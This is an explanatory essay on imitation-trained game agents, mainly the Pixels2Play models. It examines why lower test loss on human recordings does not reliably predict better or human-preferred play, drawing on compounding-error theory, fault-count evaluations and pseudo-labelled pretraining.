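# Why lower test loss in imitation-trained game agents does not guarantee play that people prefer

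## How imitation-trained game agents are trained and scored

An imitation-trained game agent is a program that learns to play a video game by copying recordings of people. Each recording pairs the pictures on the screen with the player's key presses and mouse movements, and a neural network learns to predict these controls from the pictures. The trained network then plays by carrying out its predictions. Imitation is attractive mostly for practical reasons. It needs only the game, a recording tool and some players, as Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020) noted in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, which tested the method on twelve games. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial, error and reward, needs a special training version of the game and can take thousands of years of game time.

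Developers usually track an imitation-trained agent's progress by its test loss, which is the average penalty for mispredicting the player's next action in recordings kept out of training. Test loss takes little compute to measure and has little noise. But people usually want a game agent to play well or to play like a person, and a lower test loss does not always bring either.

### From recordings to a loss

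The simplest form of imitation is behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict a player's actions from the screen image. A recent example is Pixels2Play, an openly released model for 3D games. To train it, Yue, Salia and colleagues (*Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, 2026) had experienced players record more than 8,300 hours of play at 20 frames a second, which gave about 600 million image-action pairs. Each action is everything the player is doing with the keyboard and mouse at that frame. The network splits it into eight smaller choices (four for keys, two for mouse movement, two for mouse buttons) and predicts them one after another.

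For a situation s, meaning the current frame and whatever history the network receives with it, the network assigns a probability p(a | s) to every action a that the player might take. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the actions people did take receive more probability. The penalty on one frame is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the player's actual action. The log loss is the average of that penalty over N frames:

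L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Cross-entropy and negative log-likelihood are other names for the loss. Training lowers the loss on the training recordings. The test loss is the same quantity measured on recordings outside the training set.

Suppose a test recording has just four frames.

| Frame | What the player did | Probability the network gave it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | walked forward | 0.9 | 0.11 |
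| 2 | walked forward | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| 3 | turned left | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 4 | jumped | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The penalties average 0.83. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, 2.3, which means the network was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.3 equally likely actions. A network that gave probability 1 to everything the player did would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. The jump accounts for more than two thirds of the total penalty in this example, but in a real recording, one jump among thousands of frames of walking would barely change the average.

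No predictor reaches zero loss on human play. If people at a fork go left half the time, the best possible forecast gives each direction a probability of 0.5, and its loss is 0.69 whichever way they go. Yue and colleagues, who use keyboard perplexity as their test loss, fitted a curve to their largest model's results and estimated that adding data would never bring perplexity below 1.111, where 1 is perfect prediction.

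The test loss also doesn't depend on how the agent chooses an action from the model's probabilities. The agent can always take the most likely action, or it can pick one at random in proportion to the probabilities. These two rules produce different play from the same saved model. Kanervisto and colleagues found that picking at random worked better.

### What changes when the agent plays

Every frame in a test recording results from a person's actions. If the network mispredicts the person's action at frame 500, frame 501 is still the one the person saw, and the network makes its next prediction from that frame. In a rollout, a run in which the agent acts in the live game, the agent's own action at frame 500 determines what frame 501 looks like.

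Behavioural cloning minimises the average loss over situations that the demonstrator visits, but the agent's performance depends on its errors in the situations that it visits itself. The difference between these two sets of situations is called distribution shift. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) explains that ordinary statistical reasoning fails here because the agent influences its own future inputs, which breaks the assumption that training and test data come from the same source.

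In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained an agent to play *Super Mario Bros.* by imitating a near-optimal planning program, which always jumped over obstacles from a good distance away. The agent sometimes ended up right against an obstacle, a position missing from its training data, and often stayed stuck there. More demonstrations did not help. More laps of human driving also did not reduce the number of falls per lap in the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, on a track that floats in space, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries.

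In DAgger, the learner drives, the demonstrator says what to do in the situations that result, and the learner is retrained on all the data collected so far. After 15 rounds of this in a kart-racing game, the kart no longer fell off the track. Yue and colleagues borrowed the idea for Pixels2Play. A person watched the agent and took over when it got stuck, and these corrections made up less than 1% of the labelled data.

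### How errors can add up

The classical result puts a limit on the damage. Let ε be the chance that the agent picks a different action from the demonstrator's, averaged over the demonstrator's own situations. Let T be the number of steps in a run, with each step costing between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell proved that

cost of agent ≤ cost of demonstrator + T²ε

The extra loss can grow with the square of the run's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the loss. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives an informal derivation. If the agent has probability ε of making an error at each step, the chance that its first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If it never recovers, it loses the remaining T − t + 1 steps of a T-step run. The expected number of lost steps is therefore at most about T²ε, and never more than T, since the run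 has only T steps.

Even a low error rate per frame makes a long run without errors unlikely. Suppose an agent playing at 20 frames a second has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making an error on each frame, independently of the other frames. A 60-second run has 1,200 frames, so the chance of completing it without an error is 0.999 to the power 1,200, or about 30%. For a five-minute run, the chance is about one in 400.

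The effect of those errors depends on whether the agent recovers. If each error spoils only its own frame, a 60-second run loses 1.2 frames on average. If the first error is final, for example because the agent gets stuck in a corner, the run loses about 500 frames. A 30-second run would lose about 150, so doubling the length more than triples the loss. For the 60-second run, the losses with and without recovery differ by a factor of about four hundred, even though the error rate on human frames is the same. Test recordings of competent players contain few situations that would show whether an agent can recover.

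It is less clear how far to trust the worst case. Ross and Bagnell used a small artificial problem to show that the quadratic growth can happen. Rajaraman and colleagues noticed that behavioural cloning plays that problem perfectly after a single demonstration, so the example applies to a learner with error rate ε that cloning would never produce. They then constructed other problems on which the quadratic growth occurs for every method, even one that can query the demonstrator during play.

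### The case that length matters less

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, gave the main theoretical reply. The older analysis counted wrong actions. They analysed cloning with the log loss, which most developers use anyway, and for a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation they proved, with probability at least 1 − δ,

shortfall in reward ≤ 8R · log(2M/δ) / n

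Here n is the number of recorded runs, R is the most reward a run can yield, and M is the number of policies (rules for choosing actions) the learner selects from. The formula does not include the length of the run.

The proof considers the chance that the agent and demonstrator disagree anywhere in a run, rather than on a single frame. The two runs are identical until the first disagreement, so this chance is the same whether the situations come from the agent's play or the demonstrator's, and distribution shift does not increase it. Minimising the log loss over complete recordings keeps this chance small. The 30% calculation still holds for a fixed error rate, but the error rate can fall with longer recordings because they contain more frames to learn from.

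The guarantee has conditions, and they do a lot of work:

- The network must be able to represent the demonstrator's behaviour exactly.
- It must use the same weights at every step. With separate weights for each step, M grows with the length of the run and the dependence on length returns.
- Total reward must stay bounded however long the run is, as in a game that ends in a win or a loss. If every frame earns reward, R grows with length and the shortfall can grow in proportion.
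- The demonstrator must be consistent. For one who varies, the shortfall shrinks only with the square root of n. If every frame also earns reward, the number of recordings required can again grow as the square of the length.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on the Atari game *Beamrider* and found that the shortfall stayed flat, or fell slightly, as runs got longer. But their demonstrator was a neural network with the same architecture as the imitator, so the first condition held by design. In a bracket-matching task where longer strings required a more complex demonstrator, the shortfall grew with length.

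Human players do not fit these conditions well. Pixels2Play works from images of 192 by 192 pixels and a history of 200 steps, about ten seconds, while a person sees the full screen and remembers the map, so probably no setting of its weights would reproduce a person exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They found that error under the log loss can again grow with length, even when the network could have represented a good approximation. They also proved that no other loss that sums a penalty for each step fully avoids the problem.

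Human demonstrators also make accidental mistakes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how much data a learner needs to perform as well as the demonstrator would have without those mistakes. When mistakes happen more than about once per run, learning from recordings alone can require a number of runs that grows exponentially with their length. If the learner can ask the demonstrator what to do in the situations the learner itself reaches, the requirement grows only polynomially.

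In theory, an imitator's errors can grow even faster when its controls are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) showed that a smooth, deterministic imitator's error can grow exponentially even in a system that naturally damps disturbances. This matters more for robots than for most game agents, which choose among discrete keys. Pixels2Play also makes mouse movements discrete by sorting them into bins.

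The classical bound and the reply both set an upper limit on how much performance an agent can lose by imitating imperfectly. Lower error reduces that limit, but the actual drop can be anywhere below it, so the bounds can't rank two agents. If the test losses of two saved models differ by a few per cent, either model could do better in the live game without contradicting any of these theorems.

### Four measurements that can disagree

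An imitation-trained agent can be "better" in at least four senses. Pixels2Play is a convenient example because Yue and colleagues measured all four.

| Measurement | Who produced the frames | Example from Pixels2Play |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of human actions | a person | keyboard perplexity on test recordings |
| Game score or task success | the agent | lap time in a hovercraft game; hits landed minus hits taken in a simple shooter |
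| Human-likeness | the agent | counts of unnatural movement, such as repeated loops or walking backwards |
| Human preference | the agent | comparisons based on videos, with evaluators unaware of which model was playing |

Human-likeness is how closely an agent's behaviour resembles a person's, regardless of how well the agent plays. Human preference is which of two agents' play people judge to be better, using whatever criteria the study gave them.

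Test loss and game score differ most clearly when the recorded players are not very good. Test loss measures how closely an agent matches those players, whatever their skill, so a faithful copy of a mediocre player has an excellent loss and a mediocre score. In the Atari game *Q\*bert*, Kanervisto and colleagues trained one agent on all their recordings and another on only the top-scoring 5%. The first did barely better than random play, while the second passed 20% of the human score. They also found that training loss kept falling long after game scores had levelled off, though some of that fall may have come from memorisation, which a test loss would not have rewarded.

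Because players take a fraction of a second to react, a recording pairs each response with a later frame than the one that prompted it. When the same researchers shifted the recorded actions five frames earlier (about 83 milliseconds), agents trained on the data scored markedly higher in three of five Atari games. On a test set with the original lag, an agent would get a lower loss by reproducing the delay.

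Sometimes several actions are good. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), a study of four imitation methods on a low-cost robot arm, explains that when a method picks one of several plausible motions and the demonstrator picked another, the choice counts as an error. The arm might complete the task either way. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends full-task rollouts alongside validation loss for similar reasons.

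Conversely, a mistake that barely raises the prediction error can make an agent fail the task. In one maze in the shooter *Quake*, the player must press all three red buttons to open a door. Yue and colleagues report that Pixels2Play often missed at least one unless it received a text instruction to press them. Walking past a button differs only slightly from the human recording, but it leaves the door shut.

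A more successful agent is not always more human-like, since one that fires with no reaction delay may win more often but look less like a person. Yue and colleagues found that giving the network the player's previous actions as input made its behaviour more human-like, because it learned to hold keys down over several frames as people do. The same input can also lead to causal confusion, in which the network predicts each action from the previous one and makes too little use of the screen. This can lower the test loss while making play worse.

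Preference depends on what the judges notice. The Pixels2Play evaluators counted faults such as wall collisions, missed targets and camera jitter, so an agent could get a better rating by steadying its camera, without winning more often.

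## How people judged the play of Pixels2Play

Pixels2Play comes from Player2, a company exploring AI companions for gamers. Yue, Green and colleagues (2025) described a first version of the model in *Pixels to Play* and warned that its validation loss might not reflect how well it played live. They had judged its live play mostly by watching, because preparing even one game for automatic scoring takes a long time. Later that year, the team's *Learning to play* (2025) still listed quantitative evaluation across many games as a challenge. The January 2026 paper reports test losses, human fault counts and automatic game scores for the same four models.

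### The models and their test loss

Yue and colleagues trained networks with 150, 300, 600 and 1,200 million parameters. The 8,300 hours of recordings cover more than 40 titles, including *DOOM*, *Quake*, *Need for Speed*, *Minecraft* and a dozen games on Roblox, a platform for user-made games. Every model issues keyboard and mouse actions 20 times a second. Even the largest could have issued 40 a second on the graphics card used for the tests, so slow computation doesn't explain any difference in how they played.

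The test loss is keyboard perplexity only. The networks also predict mouse movement, but mouse perplexity was noisier because some of the games don't need a mouse. Leaving out mouse perplexity is reasonable for comparing training runs, but it means the test loss doesn't measure aiming, which is much of what a player does in a shooter.

To see how the loss depends on data, Yue and colleagues trained each model on between 6% and 100% of about 500 million frames. For the largest model they fitted the curve

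L(D) = 1.111 + (17/D)^0.2336

where D is the number of training frames. The first term is the floor mentioned earlier, and the second is the reducible part. Doubling the data multiplies it by 2^−0.2336, or 0.85, so each doubling cuts the reducible part by about 15%. Halving it takes about 19 times the data, slightly more than the whole range of the experiment.

If D is counted in single frames, the formula gives a perplexity of 1.146 for 30 million frames and 1.129 for 500 million, which is a small change in absolute terms. Keyboard perplexity is close to 1 because people hold keys down, which makes most frames easy to predict. The rare frames on which the player changes keys matter more for play, but a drop of 0.017 in the average could come from either these frames or the easy ones.

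Larger models generally reached a lower test loss as well, at least when they had plenty of data.

### What the evaluators counted

For the human evaluation, Yue and colleagues used *DOOM*, *Quake* and two multiplayer Roblox games, *Be a Shark* and *Hypershot*. In *DOOM* and *Quake*, they chose three checkpoints each and ran each model three times from every checkpoint, which produced 18 videos per model. Each run lasted one to two minutes, or until the agent reached the next checkpoint. The Roblox games added two more videos per model, for a total of 20. The models received no text instructions.

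Evaluators watched the videos without knowing which model had produced them, and counted six kinds of fault:

- colliding with a wall
- shooting into the air
- missing a target, which could be an enemy or an item
- moving in a way no person would, such as repeating a loop or walking backwards
- standing idle
- shaking or jittering the camera

The score is the number of faults per 100 seconds of video, so lower is better. In its first *DOOM* run, for example, the 1.2B model hit a wall once in 28 seconds and had no other faults, so it scored 100 × 1/28 = 3.57.

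Scoring all three runs from a checkpoint is sensible. If only the best run counted, an agent that gets stuck in two of the three could look as good as one that never gets stuck. Blinding the evaluators also makes their expectations less likely to affect the scores.

The paper presents the result as human preference, but bases it on fault scores. A model seems to have been "preferred" on a video if its fault score was lower, which is not quite the same as asking someone which of two videos shows better play. A viewer might prefer an agent that bumped into a wall three times if it then won the fight.

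### Scores by model size

Yue and colleagues concluded that evaluators consistently preferred larger models to smaller ones. They also published the fault counts for every *DOOM* and *Quake* run, but not for the Roblox games, where other players make each session different. The averages of the published scores are below.

| Model | *DOOM* (9 runs) | *Quake* (9 runs) | Both games | Total faults | Total seconds |
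|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2B | 4.94 | 3.56 | 4.25 | 43 | 908 |
| 600M | 5.06 | 4.45 | 4.75 | 48 | 882 |
| 300M | 5.17 | 7.65 | 6.41 | 75 | 1,174 |
| 150M | 6.23 | 7.12 | 6.68 | 63 | 945 |

Overall average scores rise with model size, but the models fall into two pairs. The 1.2B and 600M models score close together, as do the 300M and 150M models, and the difference within each pair is too small to trust. One model's scores have a standard deviation of about 2.5 from run to run, while the averages of the two largest models differ by 0.5. If their runs are matched in the order of the published table, the 1.2B model scores higher than the 600M model 11 times, lower 6 times, and the same once. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The 1.2B model scores higher than the 150M model in 14 of 18 matched runs, which is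 harder to explain by chance.

The larger models' advantage comes mostly from *Quake*. In *DOOM*, the average fault scores of the three larger models are within a quarter of a point of one another. In *Quake*, the worst average is more than double the best, and the 300M model does slightly worse than the model half its size. On their project page, Yue and colleagues describe the 1.2B model as generally better than the smaller ones in all nine cases. In the published fault scores, it has the lowest average at four of the six checkpoints, while the 600M model did best at one *DOOM* checkpoint and the 300M model at another.

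The gap between the pairs also coincides with a change in layer width, from 1,024 units in the two smaller models to 2,048 in the two larger ones. The 300M model is twice as deep as the 150M model and more than twice as deep as the 600M model, yet it scored about the same as the 150M model. Perhaps width helped more than depth, but four models are too few to tell, and the largest one also used a different learning rate.

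In this comparison, the models with lower test loss, meaning they predicted human key presses better, also made fewer visible faults. This supports using test loss to judge play. It's a fairly easy test, though, because an eightfold increase in size might improve prediction and play for separate reasons. The agreement also did not hold for a 600M model pretrained on unlabelled video. A developer choosing between two saved models of the same size has to make a much finer distinction.

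The kinds of fault help explain why the two measures could differ. Across all 72 runs, about 65 minutes of play, the evaluators recorded 229 faults: 88 wall collisions, 61 cases of unnatural movement, 67 problems with aiming or the camera (31 shots into the air, 28 missed targets and 8 cases of jitter) and 13 cases of idling. The aiming and camera faults, nearly 30% of the total, depend largely on the mouse, which keyboard perplexity doesn't measure. Steering away from a wall usually requires the mouse as well.

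### Hovercraft and Simple-FPS

Yue and colleagues also built two small 3D games that produce a score automatically. In Hovercraft, the agent drives round a fixed track, and the score is the time for one lap. In Simple-FPS, it fights in an unchanging map, and the score is hits landed minus hits taken. The training data included people playing both games. Each model played each game 16 times. The figures are means, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

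| Model | Hovercraft lap in seconds (lower is better) | Simple-FPS score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2B | 36.8 ± 2.9 | 26.6 ± 3.7 |
| 600M | 38.1 ± 4.2 | 26.5 ± 10.4 |
| 300M | 41.7 ± 8.2 | 25.1 ± 5.6 |
| 150M | 41.1 ± 8.8 | 25.3 ± 6.5 |

The largest model has the best mean in both games, as Yue and colleagues point out, but the margins are small. Its mean lap is 4.3 seconds faster than the 150M model's, a little under twice the standard error of that difference. In Simple-FPS it leads by 1.3 hits, which is less than one standard error. With 16 runs per model, the Simple-FPS results don't reliably distinguish any of the four models.

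The largest model stands out more for its consistency than for its averages. Its lap times vary only a third as much as the 150M model's, which suggests that it has fewer bad laps. That might matter more to someone playing alongside the agent than a slightly faster average. But consistency doesn't always increase with model size, since the 600M model has the most erratic results in Simple-FPS.

In both games the 300M model did slightly worse than the 150M model, as it did in *Quake*. None of these differences means much alone, but together they suggest that going from 150M to 300M parameters improved play little or not at all, even though larger models generally had lower test loss.

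### Speed, idling and progress

Because the score divides faults by time, a model that commits more faults can still get a better (lower) score if its run is longer. At the second *DOOM* checkpoint, the 1.2B model hit a wall twice in one 28-second run and scored 7.14. The 300M model hit a wall three times and fired into the air once, but its run lasted 84 seconds, so it scored 4.76.

Counting faults per 100 seconds can give a faster agent a worse score. Runs stop when the agent reaches the next checkpoint, so a short video may mean that it got there quickly. In one *Quake* run, the 150M model had a single collision in 13 seconds and scored 7.69. The 1.2B model, starting from the same checkpoint, made one unnatural movement in 26 seconds and scored 3.85. If both runs ended at the next checkpoint, the 150M model got there in half the time but received a score twice as bad.

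Short runs also make the averages noisy. The 1.2B model scored a perfect 0 on a 10-second *Quake* run. One bump into a wall would have raised that score to 10 and the model's *Quake* average from 3.56 to 4.67, slightly worse than the 600M model's.

The main finding holds despite these problems. Dividing each model's total faults by its total playing time, which gives short runs less weight, produces rates of 4.7, 5.4, 6.4 and 6.7 from the largest model to the smallest, the same order as before. Counting faults without regard to time still puts the two larger models well ahead, but the 300M model comes last, with 75 faults to the 150M model's 63. The advantage of the two larger models is therefore fairly robust, but the order of the two smaller ones depends on the scoring rule.

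A second weakness is that every fault counts equally. Brushing a wall while turning a corner counts as much as walking in circles, though only walking in circles is likely to stop the agent from making progress. The counts must also depend on what an evaluator considers worth recording. The evaluators recorded 28 missed targets in more than an hour of play, nearly all of it in shooters, which is so few that they probably noted only conspicuous misses.

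The score's most serious omission is progress, since it doesn't depend on whether the agent finishes the level or even reaches the next checkpoint. Of the 72 published runs, 49 lasted less than a minute. Runs that didn't end early were supposed to last one to two minutes, so many of these 49 probably ended at the next checkpoint, though some may have ended with the agent's death. The table of run lengths doesn't distinguish the two. The two larger models each had 15 short runs out of 18, the 150M model had 12 and the 300M model only 7. If most of the short runs ended at a checkpoint, the larger models would also have scored higher on a simple count of checkpoints reached, which would have been easier to interpret.

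Yue and colleagues measured completion only in the *Quake* maze with three red buttons. On the project page, they report that the 1.2B model pressed all three in about 20% of trials without a text instruction and about 80% with one. Under the rubric, a failed attempt might have only one or two faults.

The problem is clearest with idling, because the rubric counts how many times an agent stands still, not how long. Suppose an agent stands still for half a minute of a two-minute run and makes no other mistake. If the evaluator counts this as one occurrence, the run scores 0.83, better than 68 of the 72 published runs.

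Malyshau (2026), in *Cortex*, ran the released 150M model five times from the start of *Quake*'s first level, for two minutes each time. The agent stopped moving at some point in every run, and its longest pause in each run lasted between 6.8 and 34.5 seconds. Of 15 waypoints along the route, numbered 0 to 14, the median run reached waypoint 1 and the best reached waypoint 3. The agent never died or finished the level.

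This is a small test of the smallest model, and its five failures are compatible with a true completion rate as high as 43%. Malyshau also used a modern rebuild of the game engine and paused the game while the model computed, so the conditions differed from those of the original evaluation. Still, the test revealed a kind of failure that would barely affect the fault score.

The starting point also affects how far an agent gets. When Malyshau started the same model from a saved position 60 seconds into a reference run, past the opening section, it reached waypoint 6 or 7 in all five attempts, though it had started partway along the route. An agent can get stuck near the first door and still play reasonably well further in. Tests from a few chosen checkpoints can therefore miss or exaggerate such an obstacle, depending on where the checkpoints are.

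Malyshau's main project was a much smaller agent, Cortex, trained on the roughly 475 hours of *Quake* in the Pixels2Play recordings. It got further from the start of the level, with a median of waypoint 5 in one batch of 20 runs and 6 in another, but it never finished the level either. Several changes improved its predictions on held-out recordings without improving its play. Giving it 160 patches of each image instead of 40 improved its offline imitation, but in 20 live runs the median waypoint fell from 5 to 4, and the number of runs in which it killed at least one enemy fell from 19 to 14. Training for four passes over the data instead of one raised its offline accuracy score from 0.588 to 0.600, but in four live runs the final model reached waypoints 3, 4, 4 and 4, compared with 6, 4, 4 and 7 before.

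Malyshau concludes only that offline metrics were unreliable for choosing between versions of this agent, not that better prediction generally makes play worse. Live results could also conflict with each other. With all 1,000 image patches, Cortex died in 17 of 40 runs instead of 33 and killed more enemies, but it got slightly less far through the level.

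## The Pixels2Play model with lower test loss and no clear preference

Yue and colleagues also trained a fifth Pixels2Play network, pretrained-600M, first on a large collection of public gameplay video and then on the labelled recordings. Its test loss was substantially lower than that of the 600M model trained only on the labelled recordings. But the two models scored about the same in Hovercraft and Simple-FPS, and evaluators did not significantly prefer the pretrained model's play.

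People showed no clear preference for either model, and the results don't show that pretraining made play worse. But pretraining clearly improved prediction, which should have been a good sign for play. The lack of a visible improvement therefore needs explaining.

### Labelling public video

Public gameplay video is plentiful, but it rarely comes with a record of what the player pressed, so behavioural cloning can't use it directly. An inverse dynamics model (IDM) infers the player's action at a given moment from the frames before and after it. Behavioural cloning then trains on these inferred actions, called pseudo-labels, in place of recorded ones. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) describes this as a two-step method, labelling followed by ordinary cloning, which had already worked in Minecraft.

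Yue and colleagues built their model as follows:

1. They trained an IDM on the full labelled dataset.
2. They ran it on about ten times as much public video to produce pseudo-labels. If that ratio refers to hours, the video comes to more than 80,000 hours.
3. They pretrained a 600M agent on the pseudo-labelled video for one epoch, meaning a single pass through it.
4. They fine-tuned the agent, which means they continued its training, on the full labelled dataset.

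To collect the video, they searched for a broad range of popular games. A commercial vision-language model screened the results by title, description and thumbnail, then cut out the parts that were not gameplay.

The IDM can use future frames because it labels video that has already been recorded, while an agent must choose each action before seeing the result. *D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025) draws the same contrast. If a single frame shows a player standing in front of a ledge, the player might be about to jump or turn back. If the view rises over the next few frames, the player jumped. A short look ahead can be enough. In *Pixels to Keys*, Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026) built small IDMs for the racing game *Trackmania* that see five frames, or a quarter of a second, and found that 16 frames worked no better.

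During pretraining, the agent minimises the usual log loss, with the pseudo-label in place of the player's real action. If the IDM labels a frame wrongly, the loss penalises the agent for predicting what the player really did.

Yue and colleagues had no easy way to measure how often that happened. True actions existed only for the labelled recordings, and the IDM had trained on those, so its score there would overstate its accuracy. The public video also looked quite different from the recordings. They therefore sampled the video and judged by eye whether the pseudo-labels were plausible and consistent over time. This check should catch a "turn left" label on a right turn, but it would probably miss a brief key press that hardly changes the picture.

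A stricter check is to keep whole games out of the IDM's training and compare its predictions with the real controls recorded in those games. Choi and colleagues tested an IDM on games absent from its training data, then used it to label more than 1,000 hours of YouTube play. Pillai and colleagues cite its keyboard accuracy in two unseen games as 63% in the shooter *Battlefield 6* and 28% in *Ogu and the Secret Forest*. Accuracy can therefore vary widely between unfamiliar games, although these figures are for a different IDM and don't establish how accurate the Pixels2Play one was.

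### Lower loss and similar scores

Yue and colleagues compared the test losses of the two 600M models after the same number of training frames. They show the difference as a pair of curves and call it substantial, but do not quantify it.

If public video were as useful as labelled recordings, the 1.2B model's scaling curve implies that going from 500 million frames to 5.5 billion would remove about 43% of the reducible part of the loss and lower perplexity from 1.129 to 1.121. This is only a rough guide, because the 600M model has its own curve and pseudo-labels are presumably less useful than real ones. Still, a reduction can look large on a chart of test loss and be less than 0.01 in absolute terms.

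Pretraining had seemed to help more in the team's 2025 paper. Yue and colleagues trained one model on a tenth of their labelled data and another on the same tenth plus pseudo-labelled video. Adding the video cut the best perplexity from 1.40 to 1.08. A model trained on all the real labels did better still, which they attributed to the pseudo-labels' lower quality and to differences between the two kinds of data. They didn't compare how these models played. The 2025 experiment also left far more room for improvement, because the first model had far too little data and soon began to memorise its recordings, whereas Pretrained-600M had all the real labels to learn from in addition to its pretraining data.

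The scores in the two automatic games are harder to interpret than they look. The label-only model's scores changed between the first version of the paper, which Yue and colleagues posted on 8 January 2026, and the revised version, posted on 28 January.

| 600M model | Runs per game | Hovercraft lap in seconds (lower is better) | Simple-FPS score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only, first version | 3 | 44 | 28 |
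| Label-only, revised version | 16 | 38.1 ± 4.2 | 26.5 ± 10.4 |
| Pretrained, both versions | not stated | 38 | 24 |

In the first version, the pretrained model was six seconds per lap faster than the label-only model. In the revised version, the two models were level because the label-only model's average had improved with more runs. The pretrained model's scores stayed the same, so they probably still come from three runs.

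Three runs are too few to settle much. If the pretrained model's lap times vary as much as the label-only model's, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 seconds, so the comparison could easily miss a real difference of five seconds. The average lap times of all four label-only models are within five seconds of one another. In Simple-FPS, the pretrained model's deficit of 2.5 points is less than half a standard error. Both games are also rather demanding tests of pretraining, because the team built them and the public video presumably contained no footage of either. Any benefit from pretraining had to carry over from other games.

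The human evaluation is the least documented of the three results. Yue and colleagues report that people did not significantly prefer the pretrained model, but they give no vote counts or significance test. Their published fault scores and the comparison videos on their project page cover only the four label-only models. Readers therefore can't tell whether the evaluators split evenly or leaned towards one of the two models.

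### Movement habits from other games

Yue and colleagues suggest that the public video taught the model movements that look unusual in the game it is playing. The video covered many unrelated games, and players move differently in each. For example, hopping everywhere is normal in some games but would look odd in a *DOOM* corridor.

Pretraining could improve a model's predictions of people while also giving it bad habits. From thousands of hours of video, the network learns patterns that hold in most games, such as that players keep running down an open corridor and turn before they reach the wall. It also learns what players of other games do in scenes that look similar. Fine-tuning then shifts its predictions towards the labelled recordings, most strongly in situations that fill many frames. Habits from pretraining are more likely to remain in rare situations, such as standing with the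 view pressed against a wall.

An agent gets into those positions more often than the recorded players did because of distribution shift, and they count for little in the test loss. The recordings may also be a poor guide to getting out of them. Working on *Quake*, Malyshau found frames from human play that resembled his agent's failures, but noted that the players in them could turn different ways.

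As an invented example, suppose 1% of frames in the test recordings show the player right up against a wall and the rest are ordinary. Suppose also that each agent, playing live at 20 frames a second, spends 5% of its time against a wall, or 60 frames a minute.

| Invented figures | Label-only | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the player's action, ordinary frames | 0.90 | 0.92 |
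| Probability given to the player's action, frames against a wall | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Average log loss | 0.111 | 0.095 |
| Perplexity | 1.118 | 1.099 |
| Probability of a pointless hop, on each frame against a wall | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Pointless hops per minute of live play | 1.2 | 12 |

Pretraining lowers the loss by 15% in this example because slightly better predictions on 99% of the frames outweigh much worse predictions on the other 1%. The agent also hops ten times as often, which any viewer would notice. The pretrained model could give the player's action against a wall a probability as low as 0.06 and still have an average loss no higher than the label-only model's.

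The hypothesis is coherent, but there are reasons to doubt it. The label-only model also learned from games that have little in common with *Quake*, including *Goat Simulator*, *Euro Truck Simulator 2* and *PowerWash*. It sometimes moved unnaturally, as the other label-only models did, so an agent can move oddly without training on public video. Any habits learned from public video would also have to survive fine-tuning on 8,300 hours of real play, most of it by people who don't share them. And a habit of moving strangely should slow the model down in Hovercraft, but the pretrained model's average lap was no slower. However, three runs would reveal only a large effect.

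### Other explanations

The simplest alternative is that the pretrained model played slightly better and the evaluation was too small to show it. Suppose evaluators compared the two models on 20 pairs of videos, the number of videos each label-only model received, and never declared a tie. One model would have to win at least 15 pairs for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the pretrained model's true win rate were 60%, it would win at least 15 pairs only about one time in eight. Detecting that advantage four times out of five would take about 200 pairs.

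The size comparison supports this explanation, since it didn't show a reliable difference between the 1.2B model and the label-only 600M model. To produce a clear preference, pretraining would have had to improve play much more than doubling the model's size did.

The improvement in test loss may also matter little for the faults people notice, because the loss leaves out the mouse, which controls aiming and the camera. Pretraining probably helps less with the mouse, since video shows how far the view turned but not the player's sensitivity setting, which is needed to work out the hand movement behind the turn. Choi and colleagues found that their IDM could adjust to a player's mouse scale from context, so this problem may be solvable. Still, the agent could have learned from pretraining when to press a key without learning to aim.

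Another possibility is that the gains were in other games. The human evaluation used only four of the labelled games, and by Malyshau's count, *Quake* makes up less than 6% of the labelled hours. If the test recordings have a similar mix, the average loss could fall substantially without any improvement in *Quake*. The labelled data also includes popular games such as *Minecraft*, *Fortnite* and *Grand Theft Auto V*. These have a great deal of public video, so pretraining may well have helped most there.

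Errors in the pseudo-labels could have a similar effect to imported habits. Players in another game may really hop all the time, and the IDM may label those hops correctly, but if it mistakes a bump in the road for a hop, the agent learns from an action that nobody took. Some actions are hard to infer from any video. Pillai and colleagues give the example of a car scraping along a wall, which looks much the same whether or not it is steering. Momentum can also keep the camera moving after the player has let go of the controls.

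An IDM can have high overall accuracy and still make such errors on the keys that matter. In *Trackmania*, players press the forward key four times as often as left or right. Two of the IDMs that Pillai and colleagues tested had the same overall accuracy, 92.9%, but on the rare key that resets the car, one scored 0.50 and the other 0.73, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed presses and false alarms. The higher-scoring IDM also received a map of how each part of the picture was moving.

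Pseudo-label errors can't fully explain the lack of a clear preference. The pretrained model predicted real key presses better than the label-only model did, so the pseudo-labels must have been right often enough to be useful. For the errors to have hurt play, they would have to be concentrated in uncommon actions, which barely affect the average loss, and persist after fine-tuning on correct labels.

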